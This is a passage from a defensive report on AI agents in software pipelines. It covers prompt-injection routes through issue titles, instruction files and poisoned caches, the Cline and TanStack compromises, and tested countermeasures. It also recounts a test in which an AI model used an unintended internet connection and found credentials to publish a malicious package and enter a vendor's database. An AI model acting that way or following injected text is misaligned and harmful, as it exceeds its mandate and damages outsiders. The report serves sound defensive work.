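4. List what the dependency could reach once it runs. This includes the agent's files, network access and credentials, and any keys that an outside service stores for the agent. For each credential, compare what the agent needs to do with what the credential allows. At LiteLLM this comparison would have revealed the owner's token.

5. Decide how updates arrive. Automatic updates can replace reviewed code with code that nobody has read, so each update should go through the second and third steps again. A waiting period also helps, and the security company Socket reports that npm now has a setting for a minimum release age. The unauthorized Cline release was available for about eight hours and the malicious LiteLLM package for less than two, so a one-day wait would have avoided both. It would not help against an invented name that an attacker registered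 months ago, and it delays urgent security fixes, for which the team needs a way to make exceptions.

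## Updating the threat model, and why existing ones fell behind

Findings from mapping an agent, testing it and checking its dependencies belong in the project's threat model. Any existing model probably relies on methods that predate the use of agents in pipelines. Most of their guidance is still sound, but teams often apply it with assumptions that are false once a pipeline includes an agent.

### STRIDE and the OWASP list

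STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026). A team draws a diagram of how data moves through its system and asks which of the six threats could occur at each part. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes spoofing as falsely claiming an identity, tampering as changing data without authorisation, and repudiation as doing something and then denying it. The other three are information disclosure (leaking data to people who should not have it), denial of service (making a system unavailable) and elevation of privilege (gaining rights beyond one's own).

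OWASP's *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* covers only pipelines. Its last listed release was in October 2022, before teams began adding agents to their pipelines. The ten risks range from badly managed accounts and credentials to missing logs. The fourth, poisoned pipeline execution, is the closest to the attack on Cline.

Palo Alto Networks' *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* (2023), a copy of the full list, describes how an attacker who can reach the code repository, but not the machine that builds the software, gets the pipeline to run malicious commands. In the direct form, the attacker changes the workflow file. If the project protects that file, the attacker can use the indirect form and change something the workflow uses, such as a test or a build script. In the public form, an anonymous outsider does either of these by opening a pull request. In all three forms, the commands run with the job's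 access, including its secrets and its ability to pass files to later stages as legitimate output.

### Four assumptions

A workflow file does not always show what a pipeline will run, although reviewers often assume it does. The OWASP list encourages this assumption by recommending that someone review each workflow file before the pipeline runs, or that the project keep it on a protected branch. The assumption was not quite true even before agents, as indirect poisoning shows, but a reviewer could then find every command by also reading the scripts and tests that the file called. An agent's commands are in none of these files, and during the attack on Cline, the triage workflow was exactly as the maintainers had written it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore advises teams to consider a range of likely behaviour, including rare but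 severe outcomes, instead of one predictable path.

A second assumption is that an attacker must contribute code. All three forms of poisoned pipeline execution involve a change to a file, so a team working from the list would watch branches and pull requests and might leave issues off its diagram. Even before agents, some workflows were exceptions because they pasted a stranger's text into a command. *Poisoned Pipeline Execution*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, recommends that defenders look for suspicious patterns in pull request descriptions and commit messages. An agent that reads issues takes in strangers' text as a normal part of its work, so an attacker routinely has a way in without contributing code.

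The third assumption, that text is data, used to hold if a workflow handled the text properly. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* gives an example from Google's own repository for Gemini CLI. The workflow stored each issue's title and body in variables, a standard way to prevent a shell from treating them as commands. But the model still read the text, and the agent followed instructions hidden in it. A reviewer with an older checklist could have approved the workflow because it guarded against shell injection.

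Filtering the text does not restore the assumption. Jha and colleagues point out that a filter has to classify each passage as an instruction or data, but passages in a software repository are often both. Documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as the commands for installing a program.

Teams tend to treat every account as belonging to a person or to a service with a fixed job. The OWASP list recommends comparing the permissions each account holds with those it uses, and removing those it doesn't use. This works well for a service that does the same thing every day, but an agent may use different permissions for each issue it reads, so a month of records gives only a rough idea of what it needs. Bishop Fox argues that STRIDE still applies to AI but the idea of fixed roles does not, since an agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. The firm suggests treating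 agents as potential insider threats.

This affects how a team uses STRIDE's spoofing and repudiation categories. A stranger who steers an agent has not spoofed anyone, because the agent's token is genuine. A log of the resulting action may list only the agent, which makes it hard to establish who was responsible. The OWASP list warns about the same problem with shared accounts, and an agent that uses one token for requests from both maintainers and strangers is in effect a shared account.

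| Assumption | Before agents | With an agent | Older principle that still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workflow file shows what will run | True if the reviewer also read the files it called | False | Limit what the job can reach, whatever runs in it |
| An attacker must contribute code | True with some exceptions | False if the agent reads outsiders' issues or comments | Keep untrusted material away from secrets |
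| Text is data | True if the workflow handled it properly | False for any text the model reads | Check output before another program acts on it |
| An identity is a person or a fixed service | Mostly true | False | Give each job its own account, and let no account release software alone |

The principles in the last column still apply because they limit the damage without requiring anyone to predict what will run. The best known is least privilege, which means giving each account only the permissions its work requires. Microsoft recommends it for AI systems. Microsoft also says that traditional threat modelling assumes a team can eliminate risks completely. That overstates the contrast, because OWASP concedes in its list that complete prevention of attacks through dependencies is "far from trivial" and recommends detection as well.

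STRIDE's categories also still describe what happened to Cline. Altering the cache was tampering, taking a token was information disclosure, and letting a stranger run commands was elevation of privilege. A team could have found all three if its diagram had included a line from public issues to the triage job and another from that job to the release. Jha and colleagues propose drawing boundaries between a coding agent and five things: the developer, the model, the agent's tools, cloud services, and the outside packages and plugins it uses.

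### Rewriting one entry

The example below updates a threat model entry to account for Cline's triage agent. The older entry is invented, but it is typical of what a team might write about contributions from outsiders. The updated entry uses the facts that Khan and Cline published about the agent as it was in December 2025.

| Field | Entry before the agent | Entry with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outside contributor | Anyone with a GitHub account |
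| Entry text | Code in a pull request | The title of an issue |
| Agent authority | None | A shell on the runner, a token that can write to issues, the model key, and write access to the shared cache |
| Asset | The token that publishes the command-line tool | The same token |
| Existing control | A maintainer reviews code before merging it | The agent's token cannot change code, and a maintainer must approve production releases |
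| Remaining risk | The reviewer misses malicious code | Altered cache files run in the nightly release job, whose token can also publish production versions |

The attacker field should name everyone who can write the text, even if an attack from them seems unlikely. Sources of text need separate entries if they differ in who can write them or which controls apply. The authority field should cover everything a command on the runner could reach, since a description such as "labels issues" would leave out the cache.

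The team should identify which path each existing control blocks. Neither control in the rewritten entry blocked the path through the cache. A model's tendency to refuse hostile instructions is a poor control to list, because results varied so much between models and ways of delivering the instructions. A team that does list it should name the model and the test.

The last field should describe an outcome that someone can check, such as "altered cache files run in the nightly release job", which a tester can try in a copy of the repository. An entry like "Prompt injection: medium" is too vague to test.

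Teams often rank entries by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft advises against this for AI systems because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. It recommends ranking risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. Ranking by impact is also the better rule for a single repository, because an attacker chooses the text the agent reads and can keep trying. An agent that handles 50 issues a day would make a one-in-a-million error about once in 55 years, but that rate describes ordinary use and is a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed.

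An entry also needs to list the facts that would make it out of date if they changed. For Cline's agent, these include who can start it, which tools it has, which credentials are in its job and how GitHub manages the cache. GitHub changed its cache management twice, and neither change required an edit to a workflow file. A team that reviews its threat model only when that file changes would have missed that the first change increased the risk and the second reduced it. After the second change, a team with a similar workflow could have confirmed that the new restriction applied, which would leave misuse of the model key and the issues as the remaining risk.

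### An entry with no attacker

Threat models usually begin with an adversary, but in its January request for information, NIST also asked about risks that don't require one, where an uncompromised model harms security while pursuing its objective. For instance, a model might satisfy the wording of a goal in a way its operator did not intend.

The clearest case is the test, described in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The model's task was to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve secret text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It got online around the thirtieth of its 1,881 actions, using credentials it had found during the task.

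A document in the exercise said that a fictional employee regularly installed the package, so the model planned to publish it and wait for the employee to run its code. PyPI required an email address, so the model tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It finally found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package.

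Anthropic believes that all 15 outside systems that installed the package belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | None |
| Entry text | The operator's task, and a document that names an unregistered package |
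| Agent authority | An internet connection that the operator did not know about, and credentials that the agent found |
| Asset | Machines that install packages from PyPI, and the vendor's database |
| Existing control | A sentence in the prompt stating that there is no internet access |
| Remaining risk | The agent harms outsiders while trying to complete its task |

The sentence in the prompt described the environment incorrectly and did nothing to limit it, so it was not really a control. It may also have encouraged the model to treat real systems as simulated. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment after only about 1 in 100 of its actions.

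Anthropic also tested whether a written reminder would have stopped the model, by replaying the session from points near the harmful actions and adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when it took three turns in between, and in none without a reminder. A threat model should therefore assume that an instruction the agent reads once, at the start of a long job, offers little protection.

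The incident only partly applies to delivery pipelines, because the operator had told the model to attack something and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The corresponding entry in a pipeline's threat model would cover an agent that publishes, deletes or changes something outside its task because doing so helps it finish.

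NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent compromises the limits its operator set by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. SI stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The definition includes implicit limits, which matters for the Mythos 5 case because the prompt never specified which systems the model could attack.

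Jha and colleagues instead include agents that are merely unreliable under "compromised agent", which they list as a type of adversary. A separate entry for unreliable agents is more useful because the remedies differ. Blocking strangers' text may stop an outsider from steering the agent, but it would not have affected Mythos 5.

### Why threat models fell behind

Researchers and security teams have often studied the relevant weaknesses one at a time. Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted development and found that most proposed defences address isolated threats. They warn that an agent crosses several trust boundaries in one task, so anything an attacker corrupts at one boundary may be trusted at the next.

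Common advice on running threat-modelling sessions can add to the problem. If a team cannot cover a system in two hours, Microsoft recommends dividing it into smaller parts and modelling them separately. That makes sense for a large system, but at Cline it could easily have put issue triage in one session and releases in another, with nobody responsible for the cache between them.

The OWASP list can have the same effect if a team scores each risk separately. Cline's weaknesses fall under at least four of its ten headings:

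| OWASP risk | Weakness at Cline | Why it might have looked tolerable alone |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient pipeline-based access controls | Triage and release jobs shared a cache | Sharing a cache is normal and saves time |
| Improper artifact integrity validation | The nightly job did not verify the files it restored | Only the project's own workflows wrote to the cache |
| Insufficient credential hygiene | The nightly token could publish production versions | Only the nightly job held it |
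| Insufficient flow control mechanisms | Anyone with the token could publish without approval | The normal production workflow required approval |

Another cause is that settings designed for a developer's computer ended up in jobs that nobody watches. Loading instructions and settings from the project folder is usually reasonable on that computer, because the developer chose the folder and can intervene. In a pipeline, the folder may hold a stranger's unmerged version of the project. The instruction-file attacks in GitInject and the settings-file flaw in Claude Code Action both depended on this difference. They show that the cause is real, but nobody has measured how many projects it affected.

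Warnings also failed to reach the people who needed them. Aikido had published its PromptPwnd findings by 4 December 2025. Daelman described workflows that put outsiders' text into a prompt, give the agent powerful tools and run it in an environment that holds valuable credentials. Using test credentials in a private copy of Google's Gemini CLI repository, Aikido's researchers showed that a GitHub issue could make the agent publish its secrets. Google fixed the workflow within four days of their report.

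In the same article, Daelman called the setting that opens Claude Code Action to everyone "extremely dangerous" and wrote that an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always obtain a privileged repository token. Seventeen days later, Cline added its triage agent, which used Claude Code Action and was open to every GitHub user.

Aikido sells security scanners, and some of its claims are hard to assess. It reported that the problem affected at least five Fortune 500 companies but did not name them, and it said that only some of the workflows had a confirmed attack route. But its technical warning was specific and correct. Its first recommendation was to restrict the agent's tools, and Khan's method of attacking Cline would have failed if the agent had no access to a shell.

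Cline's developers may never have seen the article. When a published package has a flaw, tools can alert everyone who uses the affected version, but a dangerous combination of settings in a project's own workflow has no version number, so maintainers have to learn of the problem and check for it themselves. Aikido released free scanning rules to detect it, but a project had to run them. Better distribution of the warning would not have been enough in Cline's case, since Khan's private report described the project's own flaw and went unanswered for 39 days.

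### Official guidance in December 2026

Standards bodies were also slow, though they had started before the attack on Cline. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper for AI overlays, which adapt its large catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes plans for one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. More than 15 months after the concept paper, both were still proposals, and the only outline available for review covered predictive AI, a different use case.

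NIST published its request for information about agents on 8 January 2026, a week after Khan reported Cline's flaw. NIST asked, among other things, whether existing security practices might be unsuitable for agents. Comments closed on 9 March, about three weeks after the unauthorised Cline release. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* says the answers will inform voluntary guidelines, so the request itself gave teams no instructions.

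The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners moved faster. They published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the backing of every country in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and teams could use its advice straight away.

More US documents followed in the autumn. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued their ten practices for handling control incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to organisations that deploy them. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to reduce the attacks' effects. NIST hopes the taxonomy will give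 later standards a common vocabulary.

| Document | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's CI/CD list | October 2022 | Stable release, with no later version listed |
| NIST's control overlays | Concept paper in August 2025 | Agent overlays proposed but not drafted |
| NIST's request for information | 8 January 2026 | Closed to comments since 9 March |
| Five Eyes guidance on agents | 1 May 2026 | Published advice |
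| NIST, NSA and CISA's key practices | October 2026 | Version 1.0, voluntary |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | 9 November 2026 | Draft, open to comments until 18 December |

OWASP covers agents in a separate document, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* refers teams to it when their agents can use tools, and recommends limiting each tool's permissions and requiring confirmation for risky actions. A team that reads only the CI/CD list will get good advice on pipelines but won't learn how an agent can turn an issue into a command.

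Slow standards probably mattered less in Cline's case than the other causes. Its small open-source team did not act on a detailed report about its own workflow, so it would have been unlikely to act on a NIST overlay. The delay matters more to organisations whose auditors work from official catalogues of controls. If no control mentions agents, an auditor can approve a pipeline without asking about them.

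### Did theory lag, or only practice?

There is a strong argument that threat-modelling theory did not fall behind. The 2022 text reproduced by Palo Alto Networks already recommended running unreviewed code on isolated machines without access to secrets. It also recommended limiting each pipeline to the credentials it needs, separating jobs of different sensitivity, and ensuring that no person or program could release software alone. The confused deputy problem had been in the literature since 1988. On this view, an agent is one more program that handles untrusted input, and the organisations that suffered breaches had not followed the rules.

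The cases strongly support this argument. Separate caches for triage and releases would have broken the attack chain at Cline. A token limited to opening pull requests would have protected LiteLLM's other repositories. A similar attack compromised TanStack with no agent involved. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The security company Sophos quotes Anthropic's conclusion that such environments increasingly need to be "held to the same security standard as any other system".

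But Cline's maintainers had applied least privilege to the permissions they could see, and at the time GitHub offered none that controlled access to the cache. The advice on isolation was also easy to misread, because it referred to pipelines that run unreviewed code. The triage workflow ran only the maintainers' own instructions, so a careful reader could have concluded that the advice did not apply. Isolation was the right remedy, but the usual test for when to use it was based on the assumption that text is data, not instructions.

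Isolation is also not always available. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Many pipeline agents also need internet access, to install packages or call an outside service. A team can restrict that access, but it must still consider what the agent might do with the access that remains.

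Least privilege is weakest against attacks that aim to influence the agent's judgement. In GitInject, for example, an instruction file led a reviewing agent to call insecure code appropriate. A team cannot take away a reviewer's ability to give an opinion without removing the reviewer. The older rule that no person or program should be able to release software alone would limit the damage, provided the second check did not rely on the first.

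Gaps in practice therefore account for most of the damage at Cline and LiteLLM and for Anthropic's incident. The gap in theory was narrower, but it affected the first step of the analysis, deciding who could attack and through what. A team updating its threat model can keep most of its existing controls, but it should first rewrite the fields for the attacker and the entry text, because those determine which jobs the controls need to cover.

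## Limiting what the agent can do and which credentials it can reach

A team can control six things on the path from a stranger's text to a release: who can start the agent, which files it loads, which tools it has, where it can send data, what its job can write, and which job holds a release credential. The earlier controls usually make the agent less useful because they withhold text or tools from it, while the later ones mostly lengthen builds and require a maintainer's attention.

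### Controls outside the model

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) examines four common ways to restrain a coding agent. A person can approve each command, a list can specify the permitted commands, the operator can tell the model what not to do, or a second model can watch the first. The paper finds all four inadequate for an agent that works unattended.

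As safeguards, instructions and a second model both depend on a model's judgement. Agents sometimes break an instruction, apologise and break it again, and an attacker who can deceive one model may be able to deceive another. Vyskočil and colleagues therefore treat the agent, any instructions injected into it and the code it writes as untrusted. Their system, Terok, runs the agent in a container and keeps the safeguards outside that container.

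A control outside the model works whether or not the model detects an attack. For example, the standard copying step saves the repository token in a settings file, and some of the GitInject attacks read it from there. If the maintainers stop the step from saving the token, even an agent that fully obeys the attacker won't find it in that file. Outside controls can also fail, through a wrong setting or a sandbox escape like the one Depi found in Codex. A team can test for those failures and fix them, but it can't test every wording that might manipulate a model.

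### GitInject's countermeasures

Isbarov and colleagues tested several outside controls against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four of the attacks steal a credential, four persuade a reviewer to overlook a flaw, and one runs up the owner's bill for the model. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding vulnerable code or noticing out-of-date documentation, to see how much each control reduced the agents' usefulness. They ran every attack and task five times.

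| Control | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Everything |
| Do not save the repository token on the runner | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | All four misleading attacks, theft of Gemini's model key, the billing attack |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | All four misleading attacks, the billing attack |
| Remove Markdown files from the copied repository | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | A theft and a misleading attack in descriptions, the billing attack |
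| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Everything, although the agent cannot merge |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Nothing |
| Token, tool and Markdown controls together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | A misleading description, the billing attack |
| Those three plus trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | Nothing |

Not saving the token is the obvious first step because it didn't keep the agent from completing any tasks. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the standard copying step, with or without an agent. For projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' work, they recommend combining it with the tool and Markdown controls. That combination stopped seven of the nine attacks but kept the agent from completing one task. The tool and Markdown controls each blocked one task when used alone, so they probably interfere with the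 same one.

The trusted-author control was bound to get a perfect score, because all nine attacks came from accounts outside the trusted list. The usefulness scores are coarse, since each of the five tasks counts for 20 percentage points. A team whose agent repairs builds would lose much more than that without a command line. The researchers left out their two attacks through issues because these controls apply to pull requests, so the table has no measured result for a triage agent like Cline's.

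### Who can start the agent and which files it loads

Restricting who can start the agent stops a stranger before the model reads anything. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, GitHub Agentic Workflows ignore pull requests from forks unless the maintainers allow them. The workflows identify the repository by its permanent numeric ID, so the kind of renaming that defeated npm's check does not affect them.

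A company that uses a review agent only for its own staff loses little by restricting who can start a run, but a triage agent for a public project loses much of its purpose if it ignores strangers. The restriction also applies only to the person who starts the run, who may not have written the text the agent reads. If a maintainer asks the agent to look at a stranger's issue, the stranger's text still reaches the model. An instruction file that somebody has already merged also reaches it.

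A project that wants to review outsiders' contributions automatically can instead control which files the agent loads. Removing Markdown files stopped all the instruction-file attacks in GitInject because it removed the malicious file, but it also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer. Claude Code Action avoids most of this problem by replacing only the proposed instruction files with the target branch's copies.

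Either method needs a complete list of the files that the agent treats as instructions, and the vendor can add to that list with each release. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as attack routes, but a filter that covers only Markdown files would miss them.

GitHub (2026) announced in June that its standard copying step no longer fetches an outsider's code into pull request workflows that run with the main repository's privileges. The change closes one common route for unmerged files, but it does not cover workflows that fetch the code with a typed command or start from an issue comment.

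### Tools and outside connections

Without a command line, Cline's agent could not have installed the outsider's package. Allowing only some commands protects much less. The Gemini workflow in GitInject allowed only five commands for reading and printing text, and attackers could still steal credentials through it. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on git by calling its functions from a Python script.

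Restricting tools does not help when an attacker has changed a reviewer's opinion. Isbarov and colleagues also warn that an agent that cannot run a malicious file may still be able to leave one for a later job to run.

A team can also limit what each tool can reach. Shah and Kathrotia, who showed that agents can combine harmless tools into an attack, built a defence called CompGuard. Every tool must declare which files, network addresses and settings it needs, and the Linux kernel blocks direct network connections and access to other files. When a tool finishes, CompGuard stops that tool's processes and withdraws its permissions before the next tool starts. CompGuard also tracks secrets as they pass between tools.

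In Shah and Kathrotia's tests on their own benchmark, CompGuard blocked every attack by their main measure, although up to 0.8% had succeeded before it shut down the tool's sandbox. Agents still completed 98% of ordinary development tasks. CompGuard tracks each setting in a file separately, because treating the whole file as secret when it contained a password would have raised the share of false alarms from 2% to 10%. The protection is weaker when a tool declares more access than it needs.

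Blocking outside connections prevents an agent from sending secrets to an attacker's server. In the design that GitHub describes for Agentic Workflows, the agent's container can reach the internet only through a firewall. Requests to the model go through a separate proxy that holds the model key, so the agent can call the model without being able to read the key.

A firewall still has to allow some traffic to GitHub, and Guan used that route to get credentials out of Copilot's agent. The firewall also makes coding harder, because builds need compilers and packages, and every new download source is another address to allow. GitHub reduces this problem by giving the agent a read-only view of the software already on the runner, with selected folders hidden.

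### What the agent's job can write

Restricting a token's permissions does not restrict everything a job can write to, as Cline's shared cache showed. In June 2026, GitHub restricted writes to the cache, but only for events that people outside the project can trigger. According to GitHub, scheduled workflows and those started by explicit request can still write to the main branch's cache. An agent that runs every night over the day's new issues therefore reads strangers' text and can still write to that cache, so the maintainers would have to restrict the job themselves.

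The restriction causes little disruption. Affected workflows can still load cached files but cannot save them, so a project may need a separate workflow that fills the cache after each change to the main branch.

Taking away the agent's permission to merge limits the damage, because the agent can't merge a bad change itself, but it doesn't prevent the attack. In GitInject, all nine attacks still worked against agents that could only advise, since a misleading review or a leaked token does its harm before any merge. OWASP recommends requiring approval before a pipeline agent pushes commits, changes workflows or uses sensitive resources, and advises against giving review agents deployment keys.

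Keeping release credentials out of the agent's job is necessary but would not have protected Cline, whose triage job never held them. The release job must also avoid loading anything the agent's job could have written. Khan advised Cline to stop using caches in any workflow that could reach its production credentials, because the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes of build time.

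### A design with separate jobs

A project like Cline could keep a triage agent that anyone can trigger by dividing the work among three jobs:

1. The reading job gives the issue to the model and returns one label. It has no shell, no secrets and no write access to the repository or the cache. A proxy outside the agent's container holds the model key.
2. The applying job runs a fixed program that compares the answer with a list of permitted labels and discards anything else. Only this job has a token that can change issues, and it never runs the agent or any code from the agent.
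3. The release job starts on a clean machine and loads no shared cache. It downloads its dependencies and checks them against recorded hashes, then uploads the finished package with a short-lived credential. A maintainer approves the package before users can install it. Nightly versions go out under a separate package name, as Khan recommended.

| Link in the Cline chain | With separate jobs |
|---|---|
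| Anyone can start the agent by opening an issue | Remains |
| The issue's title influences the model | Remains, but can change only the label |
| The agent runs an outsider's code | Removed, because the agent has no shell |
| The code plants files in the shared cache | Removed, because the job cannot write there |
| The nightly release job loads the planted files | Removed, because it builds without the cache |
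| The attacker steals a long-lived publishing token | Removed, because there is none |
| A nightly credential publishes a production version | Removed, because nightly versions have their own package |
| Users receive a version that nobody approved | Removed, because each version waits for a maintainer |

Removing the shell, blocking write access to the cache, or not loading the cache would each have broken this chain on its own. Making all three changes protects the project if somebody later undoes one, for example by giving the agent a shell for a new task.

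Some risks remain. A stranger can get an issue mislabelled, which matters if a label starts another workflow, and can make the owner pay for useless model calls. If the applying job pasted the model's answer into a command instead of comparing it with the list, the stranger could run code again, this time in a job that holds a token. A malicious dependency could run during a clean build and steal the short-lived credential. The proxy protects the model key only while the agent stays in its container.

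GitHub Agentic Workflows already separate reading from taking action. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that the agent requests actions in a structured form, and other jobs with their own permissions carry out the allowed ones. Maintainers can also limit the number of actions, for example to three pull requests per run. According to GitHub, the separation adds one extra job.

GitHub also states that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository. But maintainers can configure an output that merges pull requests or publishes content automatically, so the agent may still modify it indirectly. Any request from a misled agent would then take effect if it had the right form, even if nobody had read it.

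After the attack, Cline removed its triage agent, stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, and decided that any future automation of this kind would be read-only and have no shell access.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

A long-lived credential works until someone revokes it, and Cline and LiteLLM each left an exposed one active. With trusted publishing, maintainers have no stored publishing token that they could forget to revoke, and an attacker who captures the short-lived credential used instead has to use it almost immediately.

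In the TanStack attack of May 2026, the attacker took the release workflow's identity token from the runner's memory and published to npm directly, bypassing the workflow's conditions for a release. This disproved GitHub's (2025) claim, made when npm introduced the system in July 2025, that such credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused".

PyPI, the Python registry, describes the risk more accurately. It advises maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens", and to let code use a publisher only if they would trust that code with a token. Any workflow in a repository can request an identity token if it has the necessary permission. The token names the workflow file that requested it, so an agent's workflow cannot impersonate the release workflow. But an agent that can change the release workflow, or plant files that the release workflow runs, can use that workflow's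 right to publish.

npm now offers a further barrier. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue in which finished packages wait until a maintainer approves them using two-factor authentication. Maintainers can limit trusted publishing to this queue, and npm then rejects any attempt by the workflow to publish directly. Had TanStack's workflow been limited in this way, the attacker could only have added the malicious versions to the queue. InfoQ (2026) notes that pipelines can still run unattended, because only the approval needs a person.

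The queue does not yet protect every package with a long-lived token, because some npm tokens bypass two-factor authentication so that pipelines can use them, and these can still publish directly. GitHub expects to end direct publishing with these tokens around January 2027, according to its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). After that, someone who stole a token like Cline's would need a maintainer's approval to release anything with it.

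A permissive setting can also let releases bypass the queue. Since September a package can have several trusted publishing configurations, for example one for nightly versions and one for production. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a workflow needs to match only one of them, and that configurations do not restrict each other. They specify the repository, workflow and environment, but apparently not the version. If the nightly workflow may publish directly, an attacker who controls it could probably release a production version, as happened at Cline. GitHub recommends limiting every configuration to the queue. Using a separate package for nightly versions would also prevent this.

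### What provenance does and does not show

Provenance protects well against impostors because someone who publishes a lookalike package cannot produce a signed record from the real project. The unauthorized Cline release lacked provenance, which helped expose it.

TanStack's malicious packages came from the real project's workflow. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, counts 84 malicious files across 42 of TanStack's packages and says the attack later spread to more than 170 packages. Everything in the provenance was true, including the builder, repository and workflow it named, but the workflow had loaded a poisoned cache.

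According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, although several reports said the packages had Level 3 provenance. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot alter another's cache and that a build's steps cannot reach the key that signs its provenance. A build service that met those requirements would have prevented the cache poisoning. Projects on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 by building with a shared workflow instead of one they write themselves, but they then have to trust whoever controls it.

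Even Level 3 does not show that the source code was sound. If an attacker uses an instruction file to get a reviewing agent to pass a flaw, and someone merges the change, an isolated build will still package the flawed code. The provenance will be correct but won't record what the agent read. SLSA's separate requirements for source code call for a record of whether a change went through the required review. That record can prove that the reviewer approved the change, but not that the reviewer understood it or was free from an attacker's influence.

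Other checks can catch some of what provenance misses. Both workflow runs that published TanStack's malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. A more careful attacker would avoid that alert by making the run succeed. An independent group can also rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines and compare the results. If a clean build always gives the same result, this would reveal files that came from a poisoned cache, but it would miss a flaw in the source because both builds would contain it.

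### Approval before each run, or automation

Isbarov and colleagues did not give a success rate for human approval because its effect depends entirely on the maintainer's decision. A refusal stops every attack, but once the maintainer approves, the agent runs just as it would have without the check. The check therefore helps only if the maintainer recognises the danger before approving, which is hard when an attacker hides instructions in text that GitHub's page does not display.

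Requiring approval also removes much of the speed that made the agent attractive. A contributor who opens a pull request at night gets no automatic review until a maintainer wakes up and approves the run. With a triage agent, the maintainer would have to read each issue before the agent could label it, and could then choose the label almost as quickly as approve the run.

Asking a person to approve every command during a run is worse. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that this reduces an agent to a chatbot, and that most developers eventually allow everything. Much of an agent's value comes from compiling code, reading the error and trying again without waiting for anyone. The researchers would let the agent do this freely inside a container and have people review the resulting code.

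Full automation is reasonable when the agent can make only small changes that a maintainer can easily undo. A maintainer can correct a wrong label or close a bad pull request in seconds, but nobody can recall a package that thousands of people have installed or a credential that an attacker has copied.

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on what else the agent can reach. A maintainer can delete a comment, but if it contains a token, an attacker may already have read it. Permission to post comments is therefore low-risk only if the agent has no access to secrets. The number of actions also matters, since hundreds of pointless issues would take a long time to clear up even though each is easy to close.

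A team that limits its agent in this way can require human approval only for steps that can't be undone. If an agent sorts 50 issues a day, each in its own run, and the project publishes one release a night, approving every run would take 50 decisions a day, while approving releases in npm's queue would take one. A release approver can also inspect the finished package, whereas someone approving a run has to guess what the agent will do.

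This arrangement works better for agents that label than for agents that repair builds or review changes. An agent that repairs failed builds has to run code, although running it in a container without secrets can confine most of the damage to the change it proposes. A reviewing agent can be dangerous with very few permissions, because a maintainer may rely on its review and merge a bad change. In both cases, the project's safety depends on whether a person examines the change before merging it.

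## Checking whether people review the agent's pipeline changes

A team can require approval before every merge and still not know whether anyone read the change. GitHub records which account approved a pull request and when, but not how closely a person looked at it. Several studies from 2026 use such records to estimate how much agents' work is reviewed. One focuses on pull requests that change deployment files.

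### Matched pairs of pull requests

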